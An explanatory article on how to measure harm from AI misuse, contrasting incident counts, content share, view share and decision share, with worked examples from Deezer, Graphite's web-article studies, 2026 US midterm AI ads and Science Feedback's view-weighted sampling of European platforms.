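# Counting incidents or weighting by reach: measuring the harm from AI misuse

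## Four ways to measure misuse: incidents, content, views and decisions

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to do harm, such as by faking a politician's voice, running a scam, making sexual images of someone without their consent, or breaking into a computer. Governments, AI companies, social media platforms and academics try to estimate how much of this harm there is, but they count different things. Some count incidents, which are recorded events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Some count pieces of content, and others count how often people saw that content. But voters and regulators usually want to know whether the content changed anyone's decisions.

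Misuse can make up very different shares of content and of views. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts about a local referendum, and 100 of them are deceptive and AI-made. If the 1,000 posts draw 1,000,000 views in total and the AI-made posts get 20,000 of those, the AI-made posts are 10% of the content and 2% of the views.

Then someone uploads one more AI-made post, a fake recording of the mayor, and it gets 230,000 views. AI-made posts now number 101 out of 1,001, so their share of posts has barely changed, from 10% to 10.1%. Their views have risen from 20,000 to 250,000, out of a new total of 1,230,000, so their share of views has risen about tenfold, from 2% to 20.3%.

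Suppose that 20,000 of the people who saw these posts can vote in the referendum, and that 40 of them vote differently because of the posts. That is 0.2% of their decisions, which could change the result of a close referendum but not of most others. A database of AI incidents would probably record all of this as one entry, or leave it out if no news outlet reported it.

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Incident records are useful for finding out what kinds of misuse exist, and item counts for finding out how much of it people produce. Views measure how much of it people see, and only the decisions measure what it changes.

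### Incidents and severity

The best-known collection of incidents is the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports. Its editors' paper, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". A general warning that deepfakes could ruin online dating does not qualify, because no specific event has happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards", so a near miss can count as an incident in the database but not under the OECD's definition.

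An incident is also different from a news report about it. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Databases do not always separate the two. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the OECD's monitor can split one incident across several entries when news coverage is spread over months.

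For learning what kinds of misuse exist, such records work well. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes earlier researchers who sorted 321 reported incidents into a taxonomy of AI privacy risks, and others who did the same for system failures with 283. It matters less here that the records are a lopsided sample of what goes on, since one well-documented case is enough to establish that a kind of harm is real. (An empty category is weaker evidence. It may only mean that nobody noticed or reported anything.)

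The number of records does not measure the amount of harm, because a record of a scam with one victim adds as much to the total as a record of a fake video with ten million viewers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns, "Equal record weighting must not be read as equal affected populations." Its counts also depend on who publishes. A single independent research site supplies the largest block of its sources, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often than companies without them.

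An incident's severity, meaning how bad the harm is for each person affected, is separate from the number of people affected. The OECD's reporting framework records the two in separate fields. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists severity among its seven mandatory criteria, out of 29 in total, but places the number of people affected under an optional heading. A report can therefore be complete without saying how many people were affected. The two measures still overlap at the top of the severity scale, because the OECD reserves the highest grade, "disaster", for events that disrupt a whole community or society.

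### Items, views and reach

An item is one piece of content, such as a post, a video, an article or a music track. Content share is the fraction of items in a defined set that are AI-made or harmful, depending on which the analyst is measuring. A view, also called an exposure, is one showing of an item to one user. View share is the fraction of views in the set that go to the AI-made or harmful items. Platforms and regulators mostly call view share "prevalence". Google's *Transparency Report* calls it the Violative View Rate for YouTube and excludes spam from it.

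Each platform decides what counts as a view. According to the guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, Facebook counts a view when an item covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. A video counts even if nobody plays it. A view in this sense means only that a person had the chance to notice the item, perhaps while scrolling past it.

Reach is the number of different people who see an item. If one person sees the same post every morning for a week, Meta counts seven views and one viewer. The 250,000 views in the referendum case could come from 250,000 people who each saw one fake once, or from 25,000 people who each saw fakes ten times, and view share would be 20.3% either way. Reach leaves out how often each person saw an item, which is why The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) criticised Facebook for ranking its most popular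 content by viewers alone.

Platforms seldom publish reach, so researchers often have to use views instead. Pinterest is an exception, as it counts the unique users who saw each post, or Pin, that it removes. Of the Pins it removed for dangerous goods and activities in the first quarter of 2023, 91% had no viewers in that period, so anyone measuring the problem by the number of removals would mostly be counting Pins that nobody saw.

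Facebook (2019) argued for measuring views because "the way content causes harm on the internet is by being seen." The company compared its measure to an air-quality test, in which inspectors sample the air people breathe and calculate the percentage of nitrogen dioxide. The argument works well for false news stories and hate speech, but less well for harms that need only one viewer. The measure also counts every view as equally bad, so it doesn't reflect differences in severity.

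### How content share becomes view share

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest calculates prevalence each day, dividing the views of items that break a given policy by the views of all items. The view share of the AI-made items can be calculated the same way, as v / V, where v is the views of those items and V is the views of all items.

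Let n be the number of AI-made items and N the number of all items. Content share is then n / N. The mean number of views per AI-made item is v / n, and the mean per item overall is V / N. Since v = n × (v / n) and V = N × (V / N),

v / V = (n / N) × [(v / n) ÷ (V / N)]

or in words,

view share = content share × (mean views of AI-made items ÷ mean views of all items).

This is an identity, so it holds for any set of items, whatever the platform's algorithm does. In the referendum case, the first hundred AI-made posts averaged 200 views, against 1,000 for all posts. The ratio was therefore 0.2, and 10% × 0.2 gives 2% of views. With the fake recording added, AI-made posts average about 2,475 views and all posts about 1,229. The ratio rises to just over 2, and multiplying it by 10.1% gives 20.3% of views.

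The content share and the view share are equal only when AI-made items get as many views, on average, as items overall. An analyst who has both can divide the view share by the content share to see whether AI-made items get more or fewer views than the rest, without knowing the raw view counts. The content share alone isn't enough to calculate the view share.

One post has 92% of the AI-made views, which raises the mean to 2,475 views per post. The other 100 posts still average 200, so neither the mean nor the ratio describes a typical AI-made post. Real view counts are similarly lopsided (statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed), so the ratio can depend on a handful of posts.

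### Every share needs a denominator

A share means little unless its author states what it is a share of. Counts are easy to quote because they have no denominator, but this also makes them hard to interpret.

According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), the Facebook post that reached the most people in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 had 38.9 million viewers. But the top 20 posts together made up only about 0.03% of American feed views. Those posts had more than 500 million viewers in total, counting a person once for each post they saw, so the number of American feed views must have been well over a trillion.

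Counts and shares can also move in opposite directions. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) lists 31.5 million pieces of hate speech removed, up from 25.2 million the quarter before. Over the same period, hate speech's share of views fell slightly, from 0.05–0.06% to 0.05%. Facebook attributed the increase in removals to its own improvements. A reader who saw only the removal count might well have concluded that hate speech was spreading.

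There are many denominators to choose from, and the choice affects the result even when it is stated. In October 2025, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners sampled posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, giving each post a chance of selection in proportion to its views. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) puts mis/disinformation on TikTok at 25%. (The term covers false or misleading content whether or not its author meant to deceive, since a fact-checker cannot determine intent from a single post.) The researchers divided the number of mis/disinformation posts by the total number of mis/disinformation, credible and unverifiable posts, such as opinion. They then added abusive posts, and borderline posts that support a misleading story without stating a falsehood, to both the numerator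 and the denominator, which raised TikTok's figure to 43% for the same sample.

Both numbers are shares of what the researchers found by searching TikTok for keywords on five contentious topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine, and excluding sport, celebrity gossip and other entertainment. They are not shares of everything people watch there. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), by contrast, puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of all content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. TikTok's 25% can't be compared with Facebook's 0.2%, because the two figures measure different harms over different denominators. Science Feedback's own measure puts Facebook at 15%, compared with TikTok's 25%.

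A journalist could honestly lead with any of three figures for the AI-generated portion. Science Feedback's summary of the study, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, reports that 24% of TikTok's mis/disinformation posts contain AI-generated material. Because mis/disinformation makes up 25% of viewing on the chosen topics, the AI-generated share of all viewing on those topics is about 6%. The summary also reports roughly 34 million views of AI-generated mis/disinformation across the whole sample.

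A share does not show the total amount of misuse. When YouTube disclosed that between 0.63% and 0.72% of views in late 2017 had gone to videos that broke its rules, it declined to give the total, the NZ Herald reported. YouTube said that a percentage puts the problem in context. It does, but a regulator would want both numbers, because 0.7% of a billion views is seven million.

It is hard to find a good denominator for incident counts. Abraham and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes up how often harm happens per use, how much people use the technology, and how likely anyone is to report the harm, so a rise could come from any of these. Self-driving cars are an exception because California records the miles they drive, which let the researchers compare 75 incidents between 2014 and 2025 with distance travelled. For deepfakes, they had to use a stand-in. They counted GitHub stars (bookmarks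 that programmers give to software projects) for eight popular code repositories, and let each star lose half its weight every two years. Stars track programmers' interest in a tool rather than the number of fakes people make with it, and the researchers themselves call their stand-ins imperfect.

### What decision share needs

Decision share is the fraction of a defined set of consequential decisions that would have gone differently without the AI-made content. The prevalence figures from Meta, Google, Pinterest and Science Feedback measure only views, so calculating decision share requires more information.

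One is the persuasive effect, meaning the average change in a belief, an intention or an act that one exposure causes. The other is who was about to decide. In the simplest case, where each person sees the content at most once and it pushes everyone the same way,

decision share = fraction of deciders who saw the content in time × average change among those who saw it.

All 20,000 voters in the referendum case had seen the posts, so the fraction is 1 and the average change is 40 in 20,000, or 0.2%. If 100,000 people had voted and the other 80,000 had never seen the posts, the same 40 votes would be 0.04% of the decisions, because the denominator would be 100,000.

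A given view share is compatible with almost any number of changed votes. If the fake recording had spread mainly abroad and only 2,000 of its viewers could vote, the same persuasive effect would have changed 4 votes. If it had been ten times as persuasive among the original 20,000, it would have changed 400. The view share is 20.3% in both cases. A fake that peaks the day after the vote changes no votes, however many people see it.

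The formula is harder to apply to real cases for two reasons. First, many people see a fake more than once, and later viewings may add little, so seeing it seven times may not have seven times the effect of seeing it once. Second, an average lets opposite effects cancel. If the recording pushed 60 voters towards yes and 20 towards no, the average would reflect only the net shift of 40, though 80 people had changed their vote.

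Some of those voters might have voted the same way without the AI-made content, because they heard the same lie about the mayor from a neighbour or read it in a post that a person typed by hand. Their decisions do not belong in the count, and a log of views cannot identify them.

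## Cases where share of content and share of views disagree

Few organisations publish both AI-made material's share of content and its share of views. The French music-streaming service Deezer does, and its two figures are far apart. The figures for web articles and political ads are less complete. All of these figures cover AI-made material of every kind, much of it harmless, so they show how far the two shares can diverge but not how much misuse there is.

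### AI-generated music on Deezer

The music streaming service Deezer scans new tracks for traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, they made up more than 50% of all tracks delivered. However, they drew only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

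Streaming services typically pay musicians out of a shared pool, in proportion to streams, so a fraudster can upload thousands of cheap tracks, have software play them around the clock, and collect royalties that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. AI makes the tracks cheaper to produce, and spreading the fake plays over many of them makes each track look less suspicious.

If AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer and 85% of those streams are fake, real listening to them could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. This is a minimum, because Deezer's figure is "up to" 85%. The estimate also applies a fraud rate from 2025 to streams in 2026.

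The calculation also removes fake plays from the numerator but not from the denominator. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fraud at 8% of all streams in 2025. Removing those streams from the denominator raises the AI share of real listening slightly, to between 0.16% and 0.49%. The same figures imply that AI tracks attract at most about a third of the fake plays on the service (2.55 percentage points out of 8). The rest go to music that Deezer has not identified as fully AI-generated.

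The 50% is AI's share of new tracks, while the 1% to 3% is its share of streams across the whole catalogue, including decades of older recordings. Any new song has to compete with those recordings, whether or not AI made it. The formula in the previous section works only if both shares describe the same set of items, so these two figures can't establish that AI tracks get a small fraction of the average audience. Suppose that everything delivered since January 2025, when Deezer began detecting AI music, draws 20% of all streams. AI tracks would then have 5% to 15% of the listening to recent music, which is still well below half but much closer to it.

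Deezer's policy also lowers the number. The company keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why they get so few streams. A survey it commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos gives that explanation some support. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of the 9,000 participants could not tell the difference, so listeners are probably not rejecting AI music by ear. Some may avoid it because of Deezer's label, since 45% of the streaming users surveyed said they would like to filter out AI music. Separating the two effects would take an experiment in which some users still got AI tracks in their recommendations. Until someone runs one, the 1% to 3% is a poor guide to the share AI music would get on a service that recommends it freely.

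Detection errors matter less, at least for the share of deliveries. Deezer estimates that its tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. The misses could matter more for the share of streams, because a missed track stays in the recommendations, where it can find an audience, and Deezer counts its streams as human-made music.

The fake plays are a more basic problem for measuring harm by views, because the fraudsters are faking the view count itself. Analysts should subtract the fake plays to estimate what people hear, and count only the fake plays to estimate the amount of fraud. Even then, the count measures attempts more than losses, since Deezer pays no royalties on the streams it catches. The same problem can arise wherever views earn money or make a post look popular.

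Deezer's figures may soon become harder to compare over time. In July 2026 the company announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has streamed for six months. Deleting the unplayed tracks will shrink AI music's share of the catalogue without changing its share of streams, while deleting the fraudulent ones will lower its share of streams even if people listen to as much AI music as before.

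### AI-written articles on the web and in search results

For text, the most widely quoted figures come from Graphite, an American search marketing agency. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, updated in May 2026, estimates that AI generated most of the text in 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

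AI-generated articles make up a much smaller share of search results than of new articles. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that they were 14% of the articles in Google's results and 18% of those that the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Graphite collected the Google results in June 2025, when about half of new articles were already AI-generated.

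The two studies sampled different things. For the share of new articles, Graphite drew 55,400 pages at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It kept only articles and lists of at least 100 words with a publication date and hidden markup identifying the page as an article. An article that nobody reads counts as much as one with a million readers, which is right for measuring share of content. However, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* notes that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so the sample may contain too little human writing.

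For the search study, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords in ten categories, including food, news and crypto. For the chatbots, it turned 100 keywords from each category into questions and recorded which articles the answers cited.

Both studies rely on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, and its errors matter more when the true share is low. Let p be the true share of AI-generated articles, f the false-positive rate (the fraction of human articles that the detector labels as AI) and m the false-negative rate (the fraction of AI articles that it labels as human). Then

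measured share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives

p = (measured share − f) ÷ (1 − m − f).

The May 2026 update averages the results of three detectors. Graphite estimated their false-positive rates on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's launch, and their false-negative rates on articles it generated with three recent models. These rates average about 1.7% and 1.1%, respectively. Because AI and human articles are almost equal in number, the two kinds of error nearly cancel, and correcting for them lowers the estimated AI share from 49.9% to 49.6%.

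The search study used a single, older detector, which mislabelled 4.2% of human articles as AI and 0.6% of AI articles as human. Most articles in the search results are human-written, so the detector mislabels more human articles than AI ones, which inflates the AI share. Correcting for these errors lowers that share from 14% to about 10% for search results, and from 18% to between 14% and 15% for chatbots. This assumes that the detector is as accurate on high-ranking articles as on the ones Graphite used to test it. None of the tests covers AI drafts that a person has heavily rewritten, and many people may well now write this way.

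So detector error, if anything, makes the gap between new articles and search results look smaller than it is. The age of the articles widens the measured gap, because Google can return an article from any year, just as Deezer can play a song from any decade, while Graphite's 50% covers only new articles. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages that the archive collected in July 2026, but in over a third of those from after ChatGPT's launch.

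AI writing's 14% share of search results doesn't look low next to its 10% share of the whole web. The comparison is rough, because Pew counted every kind of webpage, Graphite counted only articles, and they used different detectors. Even so, the gap between AI's share of new articles (half) and its share of search results (14%) is weak evidence that Google ranks AI writing poorly.

Graphite has better evidence for that claim from within the search results. AI-generated articles made up 14% of the results overall but only 7% of those in first place. For each keyword that returned both kinds of article, Graphite also picked one of each at random. The human-written article tended to rank higher, by more than chance would explain. But the human-written articles may have ranked higher partly because they were older or on better-known sites.

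Articles that appear in search results may also go unread. Graphite gave each keyword equal weight, regardless of how many people searched for it, and counted a link at the bottom of the second page as much as one at the top of the first. To estimate the share of views, an analyst would have to multiply the number of searches for each keyword by the fraction of searchers who click at each position. Since AI articles are scarcer at the top, where people click most, weighting by clicks would probably lower the 14% figure. Weighting by the number of searches could raise or lower it. Neither would count readers who arrive from social media or newsletters. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones, but it did not measure traffic.

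A chatbot's citation of an article is even further from a view, because many users read the chatbot's answer and never open the article. A false claim in the article can still reach them through the answer, but the website records no visit.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms

In political advertising, spending can stand in for views. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American campaign ads, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October 2026. Advertisers had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a higher figure from the journalism institute Poynter.

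The 220 videos can't be converted to a share of content without the total number of campaign videos. Totals are available for spending, but they differ. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the ad-tracking firm AdImpact put spending on all political ads in the cycle at more than $12 billion. The $187 million is about 1.6% of that, and 2.2% of the roughly $8.4 billion spent on races for the House, the Senate and governorships. *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gives the research group's own running total as just over $7 billion in late October. Dividing by that total gives 2.7%, which is slightly too high because the $187 million includes later spending.

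Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, wrote in mid-October that AI-made ads had taken nearly a quarter of all midterm ad spending, but the true share at that point was closer to 2%. Campaigns had spent $137 million on these ads, so a share of nearly a quarter would mean total spending of roughly $550 million for the entire cycle. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), which also gives the $137 million figure, reports $463 million in spending on Senate races in two weeks alone.

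The totals for ads that use AI are too low by an unknown amount. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports about AI-made ads, and watched for AI visuals themselves. They could easily miss an ad that uses AI discreetly and carries no disclaimer. Expensive ads are more likely to make the news, so the researchers have probably missed a larger share of the AI ads than of the money spent on them.

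Spending on AI-made ads grew faster than the number of ads. Between the group's report in early September and 11 October, the number of AI-made ads it had found rose by about a third, from 164 to 220, while spending on them rose by about 70%, from just under $80 million. Republican advertisers also accounted for a larger share of the spending (88%) than of the ads (81%), so they spent about 1.7 times as much per ad, on average, as everyone else.

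Ad spending tracks views more closely than the number of ads does, but the price of a view varies widely. American broadcasters must offer candidates lower rates than they charge outside groups such as super PACs. *GOP's war for eyeballs* (Nichols and Kight, 2026) compares spending with impressions, which are estimates of how many times people saw an ad. In the Texas Senate race between 1 and 17 September, Republicans spent $37 million, much of it through super PACs, and got 502 million impressions. Democrats spent $9.5 million, mostly through their candidate's campaign, and got 331 million.

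Republicans accounted for 80% of the spending but 60% of the impressions. They paid about $74 per thousand impressions, while Democrats paid about $29. In North Carolina, Republicans spent more than Democrats over the same period but got fewer impressions.

At the two Texas prices, $187 million would buy 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion impressions. This range is only illustrative, since prices differ by state and AI-made ads also ran online. The AI-made ads' share of views would probably be below their 1.6% share of spending if super PACs paid for most of them, but could be above it if candidates did. Impressions also include repeat views by the same person. The two parties' ads in Texas averaged more than 25 impressions per resident in 17 days, so many voters must have seen the same ads repeatedly.

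Spending also leaves out free distribution. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, posted an ad on X that showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue about God and gender. When users share an ad like this, they add views that cost the campaign nothing. A deepfake from an anonymous account might have no advertising budget.

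The $187 million also doesn't measure deception, because the list includes ads that use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a clip of a handshake, as well as ads that show an opponent saying things they never said. Only the second kind is clearly misuse in the sense used here. Separating the two would require knowing the spending on each ad and judging what it shows.

### Meta's figure for the 2024 elections

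In December 2024, Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. This is the best-known statistic from the previous round of elections. It is a share of content rather than views, and its denominator includes only misinformation that fact-checkers rated. The figure became standard evidence that the flood of deepfakes many people had expected did not arrive.

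The figure counts against the idea that AI fakes had taken over political misinformation by then. But its denominator contains only posts that fact-checkers chose to examine and rated as misinformation. It leaves out whatever they didn't examine, including nearly everything in private messages, and any AI-made fake that they mistook for a real recording. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that are already spreading, so the posts they rate are not a random sample of misinformation.

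Meta's 1% figure also doesn't measure views, since the few AI-made posts could have received almost none of them or most of them. The difference between that figure and the 24% that Science Feedback found among TikTok's mis/disinformation posts in late 2025 doesn't show growth, because the 24% comes from another platform and from a sample weighted by views.

### When view share is lower than content share, and when it is higher

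AI-made items are likely to have a smaller share of views than of content when people make them in bulk, because an uploader who can produce a thousand songs or articles for almost nothing doesn't need most of them to find an audience. The same is true when the platform limits their reach, as Deezer does, or when new items compete with a large stock of older ones.

The share of views can exceed the share of content when people make only a few items and pay to promote each one. Advertisers spent about $620,000 per video on the 220 in the Wesleyan list, although showing that this is unusually high would require the average for all campaign videos. Items can also gain a large share of views without payment when users or recommendation systems favour them, as with some AI-made posts on X. One widely viewed item can be enough, as the fake recording of the mayor was in the referendum example.

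Fake views can push the AI-made share of views above the AI-made share of content without any real audience. Moderation can have a similar effect if a platform deletes mainly the AI-made items that nobody sees. The AI-made share of content then falls, but the share of views hardly changes because users see about as much AI-made material as before.

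## How to estimate share of views from a sample

Calculating a view share exactly requires checking whether every item in the set is AI-made or harmful. One person could do this for a thousand posts about a referendum, but not for the millions of posts on a large platform. Researchers and platforms therefore estimate the share from a sample. How they draw the sample determines whether they estimate a content share or a view share.

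### Drawing views instead of items

A simple random sample gives every item the same chance of selection, so the fraction of harmful items in it estimates content share. View-weighted sampling makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its views, so the fraction of harmful items in the sample estimates view share. For example, a video with a million views is 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000.

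To see why, imagine a list with one line for every view, so that a post with 200 views takes up 200 lines and one with 230,000 views takes up 230,000. The analyst picks a line at random, checks whether its post is harmful, and repeats. The chance of picking a harmful post is the fraction of lines that belong to harmful posts, which is their share of views.

In symbols, let vᵢ be the views of item i, V the views of all items together, and hᵢ a label that is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Each draw picks item i with probability vᵢ / V, so the average label over many draws is

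Σ (vᵢ / V) × hᵢ = views of harmful items ÷ views of all items = view share.

The analyst only has to count the harmful draws and divide by the total number of draws.

In the referendum example, AI-made posts got 20.3% of views. An analyst who makes 100 view-weighted draws should therefore expect about 20 to land on AI-made posts, and about 19 of those 20 to land on the fake recording of the mayor.

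The analyst could instead pick 100 of the 1,001 posts with equal chances and add up their views. Nine times out of ten, this sample would miss the fake recording, and the estimate would be around 2%. Otherwise, it would include the recording, and the estimate would be around 70% (assuming that the human-made posts all have similar numbers of views). The estimate would almost never be close to 20.3%. View-weighted sampling avoids this problem because it picks the most-viewed items often enough to measure them.

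The approximate 95% margin of error for a view-weighted sample is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the estimated share and n is the number of draws. For a share of 25% and 1,500 draws, this gives 2.2 percentage points either way. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so a few thousand labels can be enough even for a platform with billions of views, as long as the share isn't tiny.

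The formula assumes the same post can be drawn more than once. If the analyst draws only different posts until there are 100, the fake recording can count only once, and AI-made posts will make up about 3% of the sample instead of 20%.

### A view-weighted sample from six platforms

Science Feedback used view-weighted sampling in its October 2025 study of mis/disinformation. The researchers searched for about 100 terms in each of four languages. Together with data LinkedIn supplied, these searches yielded 3.3 million posts with nearly 18 billion views. The researchers took a simple random sample of 20,000 posts per platform and language, and used a language model to remove off-topic posts. They then drew a view-weighted sample from the remaining posts, aiming for 500 relevant posts per platform and country. One fact-checker labelled every post, a second independently labelled a fifth of them,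 and the two resolved their disagreements through discussion.

A count of posts in the full collection would be a misleading measure of reach. X supplied 44% of the posts but 4% of the views, while YouTube supplied 2% of the posts and 25% of the views. The average X post had about 500 views, compared with about 74,000 for the average YouTube video. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched X for the latest posts, which included many that hardly anyone saw.

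Views are also unevenly distributed within each platform, which matters more here because the researchers sampled each platform separately. The 2,000 TikTok posts in the view-weighted sample were less than 2% of the TikTok posts collected but had 24% of the views.

The table gives the share of mis/disinformation on each platform, the fraction of it that contains AI-generated images or video, and the product of the two.

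| Platform | Mis/disinformation (95% interval) | AI-generated part of it | AI-generated mis/disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the columns works because both percentages come from the same view-weighted sample. Facebook has a larger share of mis/disinformation than YouTube but less than half as much AI-generated mis/disinformation.

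The AI figures for X and Instagram are unreliable because they rest on very few posts. Only about 160 of the 2,000 sampled X posts can have been mis/disinformation, so the 4.4% AI share is about seven posts. The Instagram share is about four posts.

### What the intervals leave out

Science Feedback's intervals account for chance in which posts were drawn and for mistakes by fact-checkers working alone. The researchers resampled their labelled posts 1,000 times, each time changing some of the labels that only one person had assigned. They based the rate of changes on how often discussion had changed the double-checked labels. In Slovakia, for example, the fact-checkers kept 56 of 68 "abusive" labels after discussion, so each round changed about 18% of the "abusive" labels that only one person had assigned.

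The choice of search terms is a bigger source of uncertainty. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, tested this using data from the project's first round, in March and April 2025. When they varied the search terms as well as the posts, the interval for TikTok widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. Labelling errors mostly shifted the estimates slightly upwards and widened the intervals much less.

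This makes the trend on TikTok less certain. Science Feedback's first-round report, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, put mis/disinformation on TikTok at about 20%, compared with 25% in October. The wider interval for the first round includes 25%. Using the same search terms in both rounds should cancel some of the error, but in the second round the researchers had access to the research interfaces of TikTok and YouTube for the first time. These are the only two platforms where they found a clear increase, so some of it could come from the new data source.

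The intervals also leave out the error from first drawing a plain random sample of 20,000 posts, so the estimate for X is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The researchers had collected an average of about 364,000 X posts per language, so a viral post had roughly a 1 in 18 chance of being included in the sample used for the view-weighted draw. On YouTube, they had collected an average of fewer than 15,000 videos per language, so most or all of the videos would have been included.

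The sampling method may also have given the most-viewed posts too little weight. Amarasinghe and colleagues link to the sampling function in pandas, a Python data library, which by default picks each item at most once. If the researchers kept that setting, a post with a very large share of the views would count no more than any other post in the sample, like the fake recording of the mayor in a sample of 100 different posts.

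Finally, the 25% figure for all four countries gives each country about the same weight, although France has more than ten times as many people as Slovakia. The share of mis/disinformation on TikTok was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain. To estimate the view share for the four countries together, an analyst would have to weight each country by its views, which could raise or lower the 25%.

### Why adding up the sampled views gives the wrong answer

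In Science Feedback's sample, AI-generated mis/disinformation had about 34 million of the 1.9 billion views, or 1.8%. This percentage is not an estimate of its share of all views, because it weights posts by their views twice. Posts with more views are more likely to enter the sample, and they also add more to the total.

An item with ten times the views is ten times as likely to come up and adds ten times as much when it does, so it counts 100 times as much. In a large sample, the calculation therefore tends towards

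Σ vᵢ² over harmful items ÷ Σ vᵢ² over all items,

which uses the square of each item's views.

In the referendum example, the fake recording would come up in about 19 of 100 draws and add 230,000 views each time. If the human-made posts all have similar numbers of views, adding up the sampled views would put the AI-made share of views at 98%, when the true share is 20.3%.

Counting items overstates the harmful items' share of views when they have fewer views on average than the rest of the sample. TikTok accounted for 69% of the 34 million views, or about 23 million, which is 3.9% of the views of all sampled TikTok posts. Counting posts instead gives about 4.5% when the denominator includes abusive and borderline posts. This suggests that the AI-generated mis/disinformation on TikTok got slightly fewer views per post than the rest of the sample.

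The 1.8% also pools six samples of about 2,000 posts each, regardless of how many views each platform has. It is better to weight each platform's share by its total views. Doing this with the last column of the table and the views in the full collection gives about 1.6%. The two figures are close only by chance, and the 1.6% is also rough because the full collection includes off-topic posts.

View counts do have a use in a view-weighted sample. Dividing by them, so that each item gets a weight of 1 / vᵢ, undoes the weighting and estimates content share:

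content share ≈ Σ (hᵢ / vᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / vᵢ), summed over the draws.

This lets an analyst estimate both shares from one set of labels. However, the content share will be unstable, because it depends heavily on the few obscure items that happen to be sampled. It also omits items that nobody saw, since they can't be selected. That would exclude 91% of the Pins that Pinterest removed for dangerous goods.

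### What TikTok's 25% is a share of

View-weighted sampling can only represent the items that researchers have collected, so it misses any post that the platform's search doesn't return. Science Feedback argues that the method still reduces bias from the platforms' search tools, because a misleading post with many views is likely to enter the sample even if the platform ranks it low in search results.

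The search terms probably raised the estimates. Half of them were neutral words, such as "migrants". The rest were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers tested the terms in advance and dropped any in the latter two groups that returned no viral misinformation in the first 20 results. The resulting sample is likely to contain more falsehoods than a random sample of posts on the same subjects, but it misses false posts that don't use the search terms.

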